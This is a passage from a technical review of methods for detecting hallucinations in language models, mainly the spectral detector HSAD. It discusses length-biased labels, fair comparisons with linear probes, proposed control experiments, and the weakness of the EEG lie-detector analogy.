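The comparison used two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. A baseline used only the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text (such as the number of characters) and which model answered. It predicted success on held-out problems with an AUROC of 0.828. Adding the three spectral summaries and twelve other features, some of them from hidden states, raised this to 0.853. The 95% interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167.

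With only 33 solutions in the test, that interval is consistent with both a useful gain and no gain. Bulut also didn't test the spectral summaries on their own, so the result doesn't show that they are worthless. It does show that a detector can score well using only the question.

In a larger analysis of public data, Bulut used a language model's solutions to 128 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. A probe on the hidden states of the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. Bulut then compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts, and the AUROC was 0.496, about chance. A follow-up check found some within-problem signal, concentrated in three of the 22 problems. In two of these, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones.

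The token-budget control comes from a separate part of the study, which examines claims that reasoning models have sudden breakthroughs. Bulut cut solutions off at various points and recorded when the model could finish within about 1,000 more tokens. Most apparent breakthroughs were only the points where the remaining work fitted within that limit. The partial solution clearly helped more than both a fresh start with the same total budget and one with a larger budget of 4,096 tokens in just one of 178 combinations of problem and model.

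Bulut didn't apply this control to the spectral features. A token limit can also affect the labels. If HSAD's 64-token cap cuts off a response before it answers the question, BLEURT may label the response as hallucinated.

HSAD's reported design uses one answer per question, so $\lambda = 0$. HSAD did worse with hidden states from the end of the question than with those from the end of the answer, which is some evidence that it detects more than question difficulty. Hidden states at the end of a finished answer can also reflect far more information than those at Bulut's first tokens. But measuring how much of HSAD's score comes from the answer would require several answers to the same question.

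### How length gets into a spectrum

Along the token axis, answer length affects nearly every feature. The non-DC energy is $N$ times the variance, so it grows with answer length, and so do the peaks. An oscillation of amplitude $a$ that completes a whole number of cycles gives a peak of height $aN/2$, unless it's at the Nyquist frequency.

Dividing by the total energy removes this growth, but spectral entropy still depends on answer length because shorter answers have fewer frequencies. An 11-token sequence has five distinct nonzero frequencies, and a 41-token sequence has 20. For pure Gaussian noise, the expected spectral entropy over $F$ frequencies is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{F}$, or 1.28 for the shorter sequence and 2.60 for the longer one. Dividing by $\log F$, the largest possible value, reduces these to 0.80 and 0.87. A classifier could still use the remaining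 difference to tell short answers from long ones.

Every answer has the same number of points along the layer axis, so answer length can't affect the scores by changing the number of points. It can affect them through the token that the detector reads, since hidden states carry information about a token's position in the text.

Suppose a detector uses non-DC energy and every answer has a variance of 1, so that the score equals the number of tokens. Eight answers might look like this:

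| Tokens (= score) | Actually | Label from a similarity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | correct | correct |
| 6 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| 8 | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct |
| 12 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| 18 | correct | hallucinated |
| 20 | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| 30 | hallucinated | hallucinated |

Compared with the true labels, the score orders 12 of the 16 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.75, even though it depends only on the number of tokens in each answer. Dividing the energy by $N$ would give all eight answers the same score and an AUROC of 0.5.

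Real answers show a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used the length of a single answer as a detector on three question-answering datasets, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The average AUROC was 0.671 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.693 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. EigenScore, the measure behind INSIDE, averaged 0.747 and 0.694 for the same two models, and its correlation with length was 0.83 and 0.89.

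Longer answers are more likely to contain an error because they make more claims. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with one claim has a 5% chance of containing an error, and an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance. Length is therefore a useful sign of risk and easy to measure, but a detector that relies on length alone can't tell a long correct answer from a long false one.

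### Labels that follow length

In the last column of the table, a similarity rule mislabels the 18-token answer because its extra words make it less like a short reference answer. The detector's scores stay the same, but they order 13 of 15 pairs correctly under the new labels, so the labelling mistake raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.87.

The effect is easy to calculate for ROUGE-L, a common rule that compares word sequences. Take a two-word reference answer and an $n$-word answer that contains both words in order. Recall is 1 and precision is $2/n$, so

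$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{2}{n} \cdot 1}{\frac{2}{n} + 1} = \frac{4}{n+2}$$

At the usual threshold of 0.3, ROUGE-L labels a correct answer as hallucinated once it reaches 12 words. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE-L labels with GPT-4o-mini labels, EigenScore's AUROC for Mistral on NQ Open fell from 0.873 to 0.669.

Random labelling mistakes would lower the scores instead. If the two classes are equally common and a tenth of the labels in each are wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to score 0.82. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this harmless noise from mutual bias, where the labelling errors and the detector's scores depend on the same thing. Mutual bias can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In the paper's tests, answer length alone was competitive with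 established methods when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last when a language model judged the answers.

The choice of threshold makes this worse. Santilli and colleagues compared seven labelling rules with human judgments of 450 answers. For ROUGE-L and SentenceBERT, an embedding measure, agreement with the human judgments depended heavily on the threshold. The best threshold varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were, and some thresholds gave nearly every answer the same label.

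BLEURT wasn't among the seven. It is a trained similarity model, so its scores don't follow a simple formula in $n$, and its length bias may be smaller than ROUGE-L's. The concern still applies to HSAD, whose threshold is unpublished. Li and colleagues would need to show that the labels match human judgment equally well for short and long answers.

### Controls

Four controls would show how much of a detector's AUROC comes from these sources:

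- A text-only baseline, trained on word counts from the question and answer with the same labels and the same split. A second version should see only the question. The features should be simple, because a large text model might know the facts and detect errors for legitimate reasons.

- A length-only baseline, which should allow for a curved relationship. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that describe chest X-rays, found hallucinations in 59% of the shortest fifth of responses, 35% of the next fifth and 97% of the longest. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding confidence, question type and a further grouping variable raised it only to 0.858. It also helps to compare answers of similar length. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a detector called the Latent Critic kept an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 within each quarter of the length range, so length can't explain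 most of its performance. In the longest tenth, with only 31 answers, it scored 0.865.

- A comparison within the same question, using many sampled answers and keeping only questions with both right and wrong ones. This holds difficulty fixed, but it can discard most of the questions. Bulut kept 22 of 128 problems, although these contained 94% of the failures.

- Transfer to another dataset, with the classifier and the direction of its score left unchanged. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT scored 0.80 on HaluBench when they trained it there, 0.73 when they trained it on HaluEval and 0.31 when they trained it on RAGTruth. A score of 0.31 means that the features the probe had learned to associate with hallucination were more common in correct answers.

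Transfer between datasets is a strong test only if the labelling rule changes too. HSAD's four datasets all have BLEURT labels, so a detector trained on TriviaQA could score well on SciQ by detecting a length or phrasing that BLEURT scores highly.

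## Do spectral detectors beat simple probes?

Even with perfect labels, a high AUROC wouldn't show that a Fourier transform helps detect hallucination. Testing that requires training two classifiers that differ only in whether they use the transform. Both must be the same type, be tuned with equal care, and use the same hidden states, answers, labels and test questions.

Li and colleagues compare HSAD with ten other methods, but none of the ten is an ordinary supervised probe on hidden states. HSAD's lead could therefore come from its labels, from reading every layer, from its large network, or from the FFT.

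Comparisons with HaloScope give a rough idea of how much of HSAD's lead the labels could explain. HSAD beat HaloScope by an average of 15 points on Qwen and 12 on LLaMA. In *OpenHalDet*, the supervised probe SAPLMA beat HaloScope by 15 to 22 points on question answering, depending on which of four Llama and Qwen models generated the answers. HSAD's lead was no larger than this ordinary probe's, which hints that labels could explain it, though the two comparisons used different datasets and labels.

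### What can the transform change?

For a linear probe, a complete Fourier transform changes nothing. Put the values of every coordinate at every layer into one long list $x$. The DFT, written with separate cosine and sine terms and scaled to preserve total energy, multiplies $x$ by a matrix $U$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. For any list of probe weights $w$,

$$w \cdot x = (Uw)\cdot(Ux), \qquad \lVert Uw \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$$

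A probe with weights $w$ on the raw states therefore gives every answer the same score as a probe with weights $Uw$ on the spectrum. Researchers usually limit overfitting with L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. This penalty is also the same for both probes, so training on the raw states produces the same detector as training on the spectrum.

Suppose one coordinate has the values 3 and 5 at two layers. The scaled transform gives $8/\sqrt{2}$ and $-2/\sqrt{2}$. Probe weights of 1 and 2 on the raw values give a score of 3 + 10 = 13. Transforming the weights as well gives $3/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, and the score from the transformed values and weights is 12 + 1 = 13 again.

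HSAD can differ from a linear probe because it keeps only one peak height per coordinate. This discards information but gives the classifier a nonlinear feature that might otherwise be hard to learn from a few hundred answers. A fair test must measure whether the benefit of that feature outweighs the loss of information.

Scaling could easily make such a test misleading. Many pipelines give every feature the same variance before training. If this happens after the transform, it changes how strongly the regularization penalty affects each frequency, and the two probes are no longer equivalent. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that a probe's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790 after the hidden states were rescaled to vary equally in every direction. Scaling alone could make a Fourier detector look better or worse by that much.

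### HSAD's score in a rival's table

Khazem lists HSAD with a mean AUROC of 0.670, below INSIDE (0.680), ICR Probe (0.682) and the eigenvalues of the attention Laplacian (0.698). ICR Probe tracks how hidden states change between layers. The caption describes these scores as averages over six models and six datasets, but Khazem took the first three from earlier papers and warns that they aren't directly comparable with the rest.

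The 0.670 doesn't fit HSAD's own results. Li and colleagues tested two models on four datasets, and their lowest score was 0.807, so no average of their scores could be 0.670. Khazem gives no HSAD scores for individual datasets, but does give the best score among the borrowed methods, which HSAD's can't exceed. Three of the datasets also appear in Li and colleagues' tests:

| Dataset | HSAD's published scores (LLaMA, Qwen) | Best borrowed score in Khazem's table |
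|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.815, 0.825 | 0.670 |
| TriviaQA | 0.867, 0.921 | 0.730 |
| NQ Open | 0.807, 0.883 | 0.700 |

Khazem cites the HSAD paper under the wrong title, *Hidden state spectral anomaly detection for LLM hallucinations*, and gives no identifier that would help trace the number. The low ranking is therefore not evidence against HSAD.

The paper also promotes a competing method, Free-Energy Signatures (FES), which has the highest score in its table at 0.763. Khazem cites SAPLMA but doesn't compare FES with it, the same gap as in HSAD's baselines. The reported FES scores are also inconsistent. An appendix gives the same features an average of 0.798 over the same 36 combinations of model and dataset, and that difference is larger than FES's lead of 0.024 over the next method. On MATH-500, detectors trained and tested on the same model average 0.683, but a detector trained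 on Llama-3-8B and applied unchanged to five other models averages 0.840, even though moving to an unfamiliar model should make detection harder.

### Plain probes on supplied answers

The highest scores for simple probes come from tests where the model reads right and wrong answers from a benchmark. Lee, Seo and Lim ran three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of information-seeking conversations. They trained a logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty on the last token's hidden state, and it averaged 0.952 at the best layer. An MLP, which is a more flexible classifier, scored within 0.002 of the regression on the same states for every model and dataset.

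Lee and colleagues trace most of this signal to a single direction, the difference between the average hallucinated state and the average correct one:

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{hal}} - \mu_{\text{cor}}$$

Ranking answers by their position along $\delta$ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. A better linear classifier adjusts this direction to account for coordinates that vary together. It reached 0.920 with a stabilized estimate of their covariance.

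When the team removed $\delta$ from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499, which they read as confirmation that the direction is necessary. If the classifier was a logistic regression, as elsewhere in that experiment, the fall was inevitable. With $n_{\text{hal}}$ hallucinated and $n_{\text{cor}}$ correct training answers, the gradient of the logistic loss at zero weights is

$$-\frac{n_{\text{hal}}\, n_{\text{cor}}}{n_{\text{hal}} + n_{\text{cor}}}\left(\mu_{\text{hal}} - \mu_{\text{cor}}\right)$$

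The constant term already matches the share of hallucinated answers. Removing $\delta$ makes the two averages equal, so the gradient is zero when the weights are zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best solution, and the classifier gives every answer the same score. This would happen with any model and any labels.

The result also doesn't show that hallucination has only one underlying sign. Suppose a hundred unrelated clues each raise a different coordinate in hallucinated answers. The vector $\delta$ then has an entry for each clue, so removing $\delta$ stops a linear classifier from using any of them. The MLP's failure to improve on the linear probe is better evidence that the signal is simple, at least within one layer.

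Total spectral energy and leading singular values mostly reflect the directions with the largest variance, so detectors that use them may largely miss the direction $\delta$, which accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, keeping the five highest-variance directions gave an AUROC of 0.795, while keeping five directions chosen using the labels gave 0.926. HSAD is less exposed to this problem because it keeps every coordinate separate.

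All these figures depend on the supplied answers. In a small follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, the single-layer probe scored 0.943 on supplied answers. Using the $\delta$ from those answers to rank 817 answers the model wrote itself gave an AUROC of 0.477. The generated answers might have a usable direction of their own, but the team reports no probe trained on them.

The supplied answers could also make the task easier than it looks. Answer length alone scored at most 0.610, which rules out length as the shortcut but not wording or style. The team balanced its training and test sets by label but doesn't mention keeping all the answers to a question in the same set. TruthfulQA has about five answers per question, some of them close paraphrases, so a probe may have trained on a rewording of a test answer.

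*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports similar results for models compressed to four bits per weight, which fit on an 8 GB graphics card. Linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000 on four datasets, again with supplied answers, and an MLP never beat them by more than 0.01. INSIDE scored between 0.433 and 0.529, but the comparison was uneven because INSIDE measured how much newly sampled answers varied, while the labels belonged to supplied answers that it never processed.

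The probe scores are also somewhat inflated. Each dataset had 400 items, 80 of them for testing, and Aiersilan reports the best result from about 30 layers on those 80. With 80 test items, an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. The scores of 1.000 come from a synthetic dataset with 200 true statements built on 78 facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, so unless the wording varied, many test items must also have appeared in the training data. The study has no uncompressed models for comparison, so it shows that probes still work after compression but not how much accuracy they lose.

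### Plain probes on the model's own answers

*OpenHalDet* is closer to real use because each model writes its own answers and every detector gets the same answers, labels and splits. These are its AUROCs for question answering, averaged over up to eight datasets:

| Detector | Needs hallucination labels? | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
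| PRISM | yes | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| MIND | no | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| ICR Probe | yes | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| EigenScore (INSIDE) | no | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | no | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

SAPLMA scores well below the 0.9-plus seen on supplied answers, although it remains among the best methods. The eigenvalue-based EigenScore trails SAPLMA by 12 to 22 points. EigenScore uses no labels, so this gap isn't a fair measure of eigenvalues. But perplexity also uses no labels, and it beats EigenScore on all four models even though it needs only one answer and EigenScore needs several.

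In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to varying only the features. They extracted 19 feature sets from the same generated answers, using five models and seven datasets, and trained the same linear probe on each set. When training and test answers came from the same dataset, four simple feature sets did consistently well: the last token's hidden state, the average hidden state over the answer, and two summaries of attention. Neither of the two feature sets that track the hidden state across layers was among those four.

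When Srey and colleagues tested the probes on other datasets, raw hidden states lost much of their advantage. More compressed features, such as measures of how widely the internal states disperse, kept more of their accuracy. More flexible networks usually transferred worse than linear probes.

A detector that uses a small set of spectral features might do worse on familiar questions than a probe that reads the full 4,096-number hidden state, but better on new ones. HSAD may not share this advantage, because it has as many inputs as the probe and feeds them into a large network.

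### Do gains from several layers need frequencies?

ICR Probe, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, is one of several detectors that combine layers without a Fourier transform. It compares each layer's update to the hidden state with the attention weights, then tracks the resulting scores across layers. It has performed poorly in other groups' tests, with scores around 0.60 in *OpenHalDet* and an average of 0.578 on the supplied answers used by Lee and colleagues, who note that its designers meant it for answers a model is generating. Lee and colleagues' simplified adaptation, which uses the ratios and angles between neighbouring states, reached 0.798 on the same data. The 22-point difference between these versions is a reason for caution about any detector that a rival has reimplemented.

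The same study has other comparisons between one layer and several:

| Input | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.952 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Randomly chosen layer | 0.918 |
| Average prediction from five selected layers | 0.954 |
| Average prediction from all layers | 0.944 |
| Cross-layer attention probe of Suresh and colleagues | 0.928 |
| Three layers joined end to end | 0.870 |
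| Differences between neighbouring layers | 0.810 |
| Shape of the hidden state's length across layers | 0.773 |

Adding more layers to the best one barely helps here, but the choice of layer matters. On TruthfulQA, a random layer scored 0.879 and the best one 0.940. A poorly chosen layer could therefore explain some of the drop that Li and colleagues saw when they limited HSAD to a single layer.

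The last few rows look too low to be a fair test of those inputs. On their own, the three joined layers score 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934. A logistic regression on all three could match the middle layer by giving the other two zero weight, yet it scored seven points lower. Extra inputs can cause overfitting, but a loss of that size suggests poor tuning or some other fault in the set-up. The differences between neighbouring layers should also score above 0.810 if the probe receives all of them, because the first $\ell$ differences add up to $h^{\ell} - h^0$, layer $\ell$'s state minus the token's initial vector.

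These rows are among twelve alternatives that, according to the study, its logistic regression matches or beats. Eleven of them score between 0.680 and 0.890, and the twelfth applies only to transfer between datasets. A Fourier feature might have scored just as badly in this set-up, and that would tell us little about frequencies. The attention probe was at a smaller disadvantage, since it trained on two-thirds of the data in each round while the logistic regression trained on four-fifths.

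A stronger case for several layers comes from Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*. Their detector, LOTUS, reads layers 15 to 23 at every token of the answer. For each layer and coordinate it records the largest value over the tokens, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles of the change from one layer to the next. Each of these three summaries forms a matrix $X$ with one row per layer, which LOTUS compresses from both sides:

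$$G = U_L^{\top} X\, U_F$$

Here $U_L$ holds four or five patterns of weights across the nine layers, and $U_F$ holds 64 patterns across the coordinates. LOTUS learns both from unlabelled answers. Each answer yields 896 numbers, which go to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Sharma and colleagues tested LOTUS on four question-answering datasets, with the same two language models that Li and colleagues used for HSAD, and report better detection than recent competitors.

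Like a Fourier transform, the matrix $U_L$ describes a column of layer values as a mixture of patterns. The DFT's patterns are waves fixed in advance, while LOTUS uses the patterns that capture the most energy in real hidden states. LOTUS can therefore use several layers without any notion of frequency. Replacing $U_L$ with the same number of cosine waves, and changing nothing else, would show whether waves are a good choice. If they did as well as the learned patterns, a frequency description would at least be compact.

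### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a Fourier feature of hidden states, although *OpenHalDet* covers 16 detectors, Srey and colleagues cover 19 feature sets, and Lee and colleagues cover 12 alternatives. The comparison would take little new work, because the LOTUS set-up shares both models and three datasets with HSAD.

Sharma and colleagues generate ten answers per question and keep all ten on the same side of the train/test split. They also report AUROC within questions. They note that the released code for HARP, a later detector from the group that made HSAD, allows answers to the same question to appear in both training and test data, which can inflate scores. The main thing to change in their set-up is the labelling, which relies on ROUGE-L and BLEURT. It would be safer to use a judge model and have people check a sample of its labels.

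The classifiers would then receive these inputs, with the sizes given for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

| Input | Numbers per answer | What comparing it with HSAD would test |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, chosen on training data | 4,096 | whether HSAD's features beat a plain probe |
| Average of all layer outputs | 4,096 | whether a layer sum is enough |
| Size of that average, ignoring sign | 4,096 | whether HSAD's magnitudes add anything to the size of the sum |
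| All 32 layer outputs joined | 131,072 | whether a classifier finds better combinations itself |
| Standard deviation of each HSAD column | 4,096 | whether frequency matters beyond the amount of variation |
| Largest match with random patterns | 4,096 | whether waves are better than arbitrary patterns |
| HSAD's peak heights | 4,096 | – |

To make the random patterns, a researcher would subtract each column's mean and apply one fixed random rotation to the remaining 127 dimensions. The researcher would then group the rotated values as the DFT groups its cosine and sine terms, into 63 pairs and one single value. This gives 64 magnitudes, as many as HSAD has. The total energy is also the same, and only the shapes of the patterns differ. If the random patterns did as well as the waves, HSAD wouldn't need frequencies.

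HSAD might beat the random patterns simply because its Nyquist component contains the layer sum, which a random rotation would spread across its components. The two rows with averages are included to check for this.

Every input should be tested with both a logistic regression and HSAD's own network, with the penalty strength chosen separately for each combination on training data. Otherwise the joined layers, which have 32 times as many features, could score worse through overfitting alone. A simple check on the code is that the full 128-vector stack and its complete, energy-preserving DFT must give identical scores with an L2-penalized logistic regression, as long as the features aren't rescaled in between.

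Detecting a small difference between two detectors takes many test questions. Suppose both detectors have AUROCs near 0.85, half the answers are hallucinated, and the random errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5. An experiment would then need about 3,000 separate questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02. TriviaQA's test set is almost exactly that size. With TruthfulQA's 245 questions, an experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.07 or more.

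Running the same classifiers on another dataset would show whether compression helps with transfer, and varying the number of labels would show whether it helps when labels are scarce. Lee and colleagues found that a few directions chosen with the labels beat the full hidden state with 200 or fewer training examples, but the full state did better with 500 or more. HSAD's peaks might also help with few labels, even if they don't help with many.

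### Cost and labels

The FFT takes very little computation. Transforming HSAD's 4,096 columns takes a few million arithmetic operations, while an 8-billion-parameter model does about 16 billion to process one token. The difference in storage is larger. At 16 bits per number, one layer's state takes 8 kilobytes and HSAD's stack takes a megabyte. For 10,000 training answers, that is about 80 megabytes for the single layer and 10 gigabytes for the stack. A researcher who computes the peaks immediately can discard the stack and save only 8 kilobytes per answer.

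| Detector | Answers generated | Main extra work | Hallucination labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | one | one weighted sum | yes |
| HSAD | one | 4,096 short FFTs and a network with at least a million weights | yes |
| LOTUS | one | summaries over nine layers, compression and a random forest | yes, for the final classifier |
| FES | one | eigenvalues of an attention matrix at every layer | yes, in its main version |
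| INSIDE | several | eigenvalues of a small covariance matrix | no |

Choosing a layer for the linear probe adds little computing time. Lee and colleagues scored every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds. FES takes about 0.4 seconds per answer for texts of up to 512 tokens, including the language model's processing, and the time for its eigenvalue step grows with the cube of the text's length.

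HSAD hasn't been shown to need fewer labelled answers than a linear probe. Srey and colleagues found that probes on hidden states became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled answers and improved only modestly with more. HSAD's smallest training set had about 570, and Li and colleagues didn't report results with fewer. Khazem found that FES reached 0.84 on HaluEval with 100 labels, compared with 0.86 with the full training set.

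Probes trained on one dataset still need labels from the next to work well. Lee and colleagues adapted probes trained on one dataset with 500 examples from another, and the average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on the new dataset. A Fourier detector that worked without labels would avoid this problem, and it should be compared with perplexity and INSIDE, which also need no labels.

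## Does the language of frequencies explain anything about hallucination?

Even if a spectral detector beat every simple probe, we wouldn't know why it worked. A classifier only needs a feature that correlates with errors, whatever we call it. To explain why the detector works, we would also need to know what the feature corresponds to in the model and how changing it would affect the answer.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examines "H-neurons", a small set of units in the MLP sublayers whose activity predicts hallucination but does not seem to explain it. In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, setting these units to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points, which is consistent with chance. Zeroing randomly chosen units changed it by about zero. The paper concludes that H-neurons are markers of hallucination and that the tendency to hallucinate is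 probably spread over many more units, since H-neurons make up less than 0.1% of the total.

### Three tests

A claim that some frequency explains hallucination should pass three tests:

- The frequency corresponds to something identifiable, such as the length of a clause, so that researchers can say in advance which frequency to look at.
- Order matters. Shuffling the recorded states keeps all their values, so it should destroy the effect if the effect really depends on frequency.
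- Changing that frequency alters the model's answers in the predicted way, and an equally large change elsewhere does not.

For graph frequencies, the shuffle would give each token another token's hidden state while leaving the attention links in place.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) has a good control for the intervention test. It examines whether the singular values of the hidden states influence how attention sinks (tokens that attract a large share of attention) form. The experiment changes the 32 largest singular values in a direction learned from training data and compares the effect with that of random changes of equal size. It also checks that the change hasn't altered the sink at the layer where it was made, since that would mean the experiment had created the outcome it was meant to predict.

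Frequency passes the intervention test in some networks. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) examines a network that predicts the continuation of sine waves. For 50 pairs of waves, the experiment replaced the network's internal state for one wave with its state for the other. From the second layer on, this shifted the prediction almost entirely to the other wave's frequency. Replacing a whole state transfers everything in it, so a narrower version of the experiment replaces only the directions that track frequency and compares the effect with that of replacing random directions. The frequencies in this study are known properties of the input, measured in cycles per second, so their meaning is clear.

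### The lie-detector analogy

Li and colleagues present HSAD as a lie detector for language models. They start from studies of people, where fabricating information raises mental effort, makes attention fluctuate and changes the spectrum of an electroencephalogram (EEG). They say language models behave similarly when they fabricate, so hidden states across the layers should contain a comparable signal. They cite a study of brain recordings for the claim about people but nothing for the claim about models.

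A lie involves a conflict between what a speaker believes and what they say, but a model that gives the wrong year may have no correct year stored. HSAD's labels don't separate these errors from ones where the model has the correct answer stored but gives a different one. If hallucination involved the same conflict as lying, the spectral signal should be strongest on questions that the model gets right in other attempts, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

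EEG frequencies are also measured in cycles per second, and layers have no equivalent common unit. An EEG electrode measures the voltage at one place hundreds of times per second. A rhythm of 10 cycles per second stays at 10 if researchers double the sampling rate, and they can look for the same rhythm in another person. A change that spreads over a language model's whole stack takes 32 layers in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so its frequency in cycles per layer differs between the two models. Counting cycles per stack would make the frequencies equal, but the models provide no basis for choosing one unit over the other.

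An EEG also samples one continuing process, while each layer applies its own weights once. This matters because repetition is what gives a system a frequency of its own. Suppose every layer applied the same matrix $M$:

$$h^{\ell} = M h^{\ell-1}$$

If $M$ rotates a two-coordinate state by 90 degrees at every layer, a state that starts at (1, 0) goes to (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0). Each coordinate repeats every four layers, and this period is a property of $M$. If four successive layers rotate the state by 90, 10, 200 and 60 degrees instead, the DFT still produces a spectrum, but none of its frequencies is a property of any one layer. The analogy would be closer for a model that runs the same layer many times, but LLaMA and Qwen don't do this.

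The best reply to this criticism is that residual connections make neighbouring layers comparable. The values of coordinate 700 at layers 12 and 13 are successive values of one running sum, so their difference is what layer 13 added. Without residual connections, a layer could rearrange the coordinates, and subtracting one state from the next would compare unrelated numbers. The logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to intermediate states, depends on the same property.

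The reply works for rates of change. Researchers can reasonably ask how much a state changes at each layer, or at which layer the updates start to reinforce what is already there, as Csordás, Manning and Potts did. Chakrabarti and colleagues' wavelet study of metaphor is reasonable on the same grounds. But measuring a rate of change only requires subtracting one state from the next. To call a change a rhythm, researchers would have to show that it recurs at regular intervals, and residual connections don't ensure that it does.

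HSAD's features give little evidence of a rhythm. They don't record which frequency was strongest, and the Nyquist component, which is probably the strongest in many coordinates, stays the same when whole layers are reordered.

### Can a pattern across layers cause anything?

Layer 20 receives the state that layer 19 produced and information from earlier tokens at the same depth, but not the states from layers 1 to 18. If a token reached the same state at layer 19 by a smooth route or an oscillating one, layers 20 to 32 would compute the same thing either way, provided the earlier tokens' states were also the same.

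An oscillation across layers can therefore affect a token's remaining computation only through the current state. Later tokens can use attention to access what each layer stored for this token, but only one layer at a time. HSAD analyzes the step that produces the final token, so no later tokens can do this.

This is a problem for the intervention test but not for detection, since a symptom can be a reliable sign of a disease without causing it. In the test, a filter across layers needs the states from every layer, but changing the state at layer 5 also changes what layers 6 to 32 compute. A researcher could record a complete pass, filter the recorded states and write them back during a second pass. But at the token being edited, each write would replace what the layers below had computed, so only the last write would affect the answer, and the experiment would amount to editing a single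 hidden state.

### The masking experiment

In their Chinese paper, Li and colleagues report that masking coordinates that had large spectral amplitudes made the model fail questions or switch languages. They say these changes were consistent and reproducible over many trials.

The experiment shows that some of the masked coordinates matter to the model, but it can't show that their frequencies matter, because masking a coordinate removes all its frequencies at once. For example, masking turns a coordinate with values (1, 3, 2, 6) into (0, 0, 0, 0). Removing only the Nyquist component would give (2.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5), which keeps the mean of 3 and all the slower variation.

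To add the missing control for size, Li and colleagues could pair each coordinate that has a large spectral peak with one that has a similar average absolute value across the layers but a smaller peak, then mask the second one instead. If masking either set caused the same failures, size would explain the result. Suitable pairs might be hard to find, because a coordinate that stays large and keeps its sign also has a large layer sum and so a large Nyquist component. If too few pairs exist, the peak measures almost the same thing as size, and no masking experiment could separate their effects.

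A second control would mask the same number of coordinates at random. Li and colleagues' evidence is a figure with examples. They don't report how many coordinates they masked, which layers were involved, what share of answers changed, or a result for either control.

Even with those controls, the outcome would provide little evidence about hallucination. Switching from Chinese to English isn't a factual error, and almost any serious damage to a model will make it fail questions it used to get right. Changing the spectral feature would provide stronger evidence if it corrected wrong answers and left correct ones unchanged.

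### Fingerprints of error types

Noël claims that different kinds of error leave distinct "spectral fingerprints" in the attention graph. In this account, logical contradictions make the spectrum unstable, semantic errors shift connectivity, and substitutions, such as swapping one name for another, have an intermediate effect.

If this is right, we should be able to tell from the spectrum what kind of error a new text contains, which a hallucination score can't show. This would be easy to test by hiding the error types and trying to recover them from the spectrum. The detector in the paper only separates factual statements from hallucinated ones, so its results don't test this.

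The evidence of instability also has a simpler explanation. Noël reports that logical errors vary strongly from run to run, but the three runs appear to be three different sentences: "Two plus two equals seven", "Shakespeare was born after he died" and "Five is smaller than three". A model given the same sentence twice computes the same states, apart from rounding, so the variation must come from differences between the sentences, such as their length, vocabulary and grammar. Three true sentences that differed as much might produce just as much variation.

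Three examples per type are far too few to rule out a chance difference between the prompts. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026) describes an experiment with 15 prompts per type, in which one measure distinguished two hallucination types along the directions of greatest variance in all 20 repetitions. The separation disappeared with a more varied set of 30 prompts per type, because the original prompts had happened to differ along those directions.

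The fingerprints also change between models. In the GPT-2 family, semantic errors had the same spectral entropy as true statements, within the limits of what could be distinguished, while substitutions raised it by about 0.03. In Phi-3-mini, semantic errors raised entropy from 1.05 to 1.36, and they raised it less in Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B. A rise in entropy would therefore be evidence for a semantic error in Phi-3-mini but against one in GPT-2.

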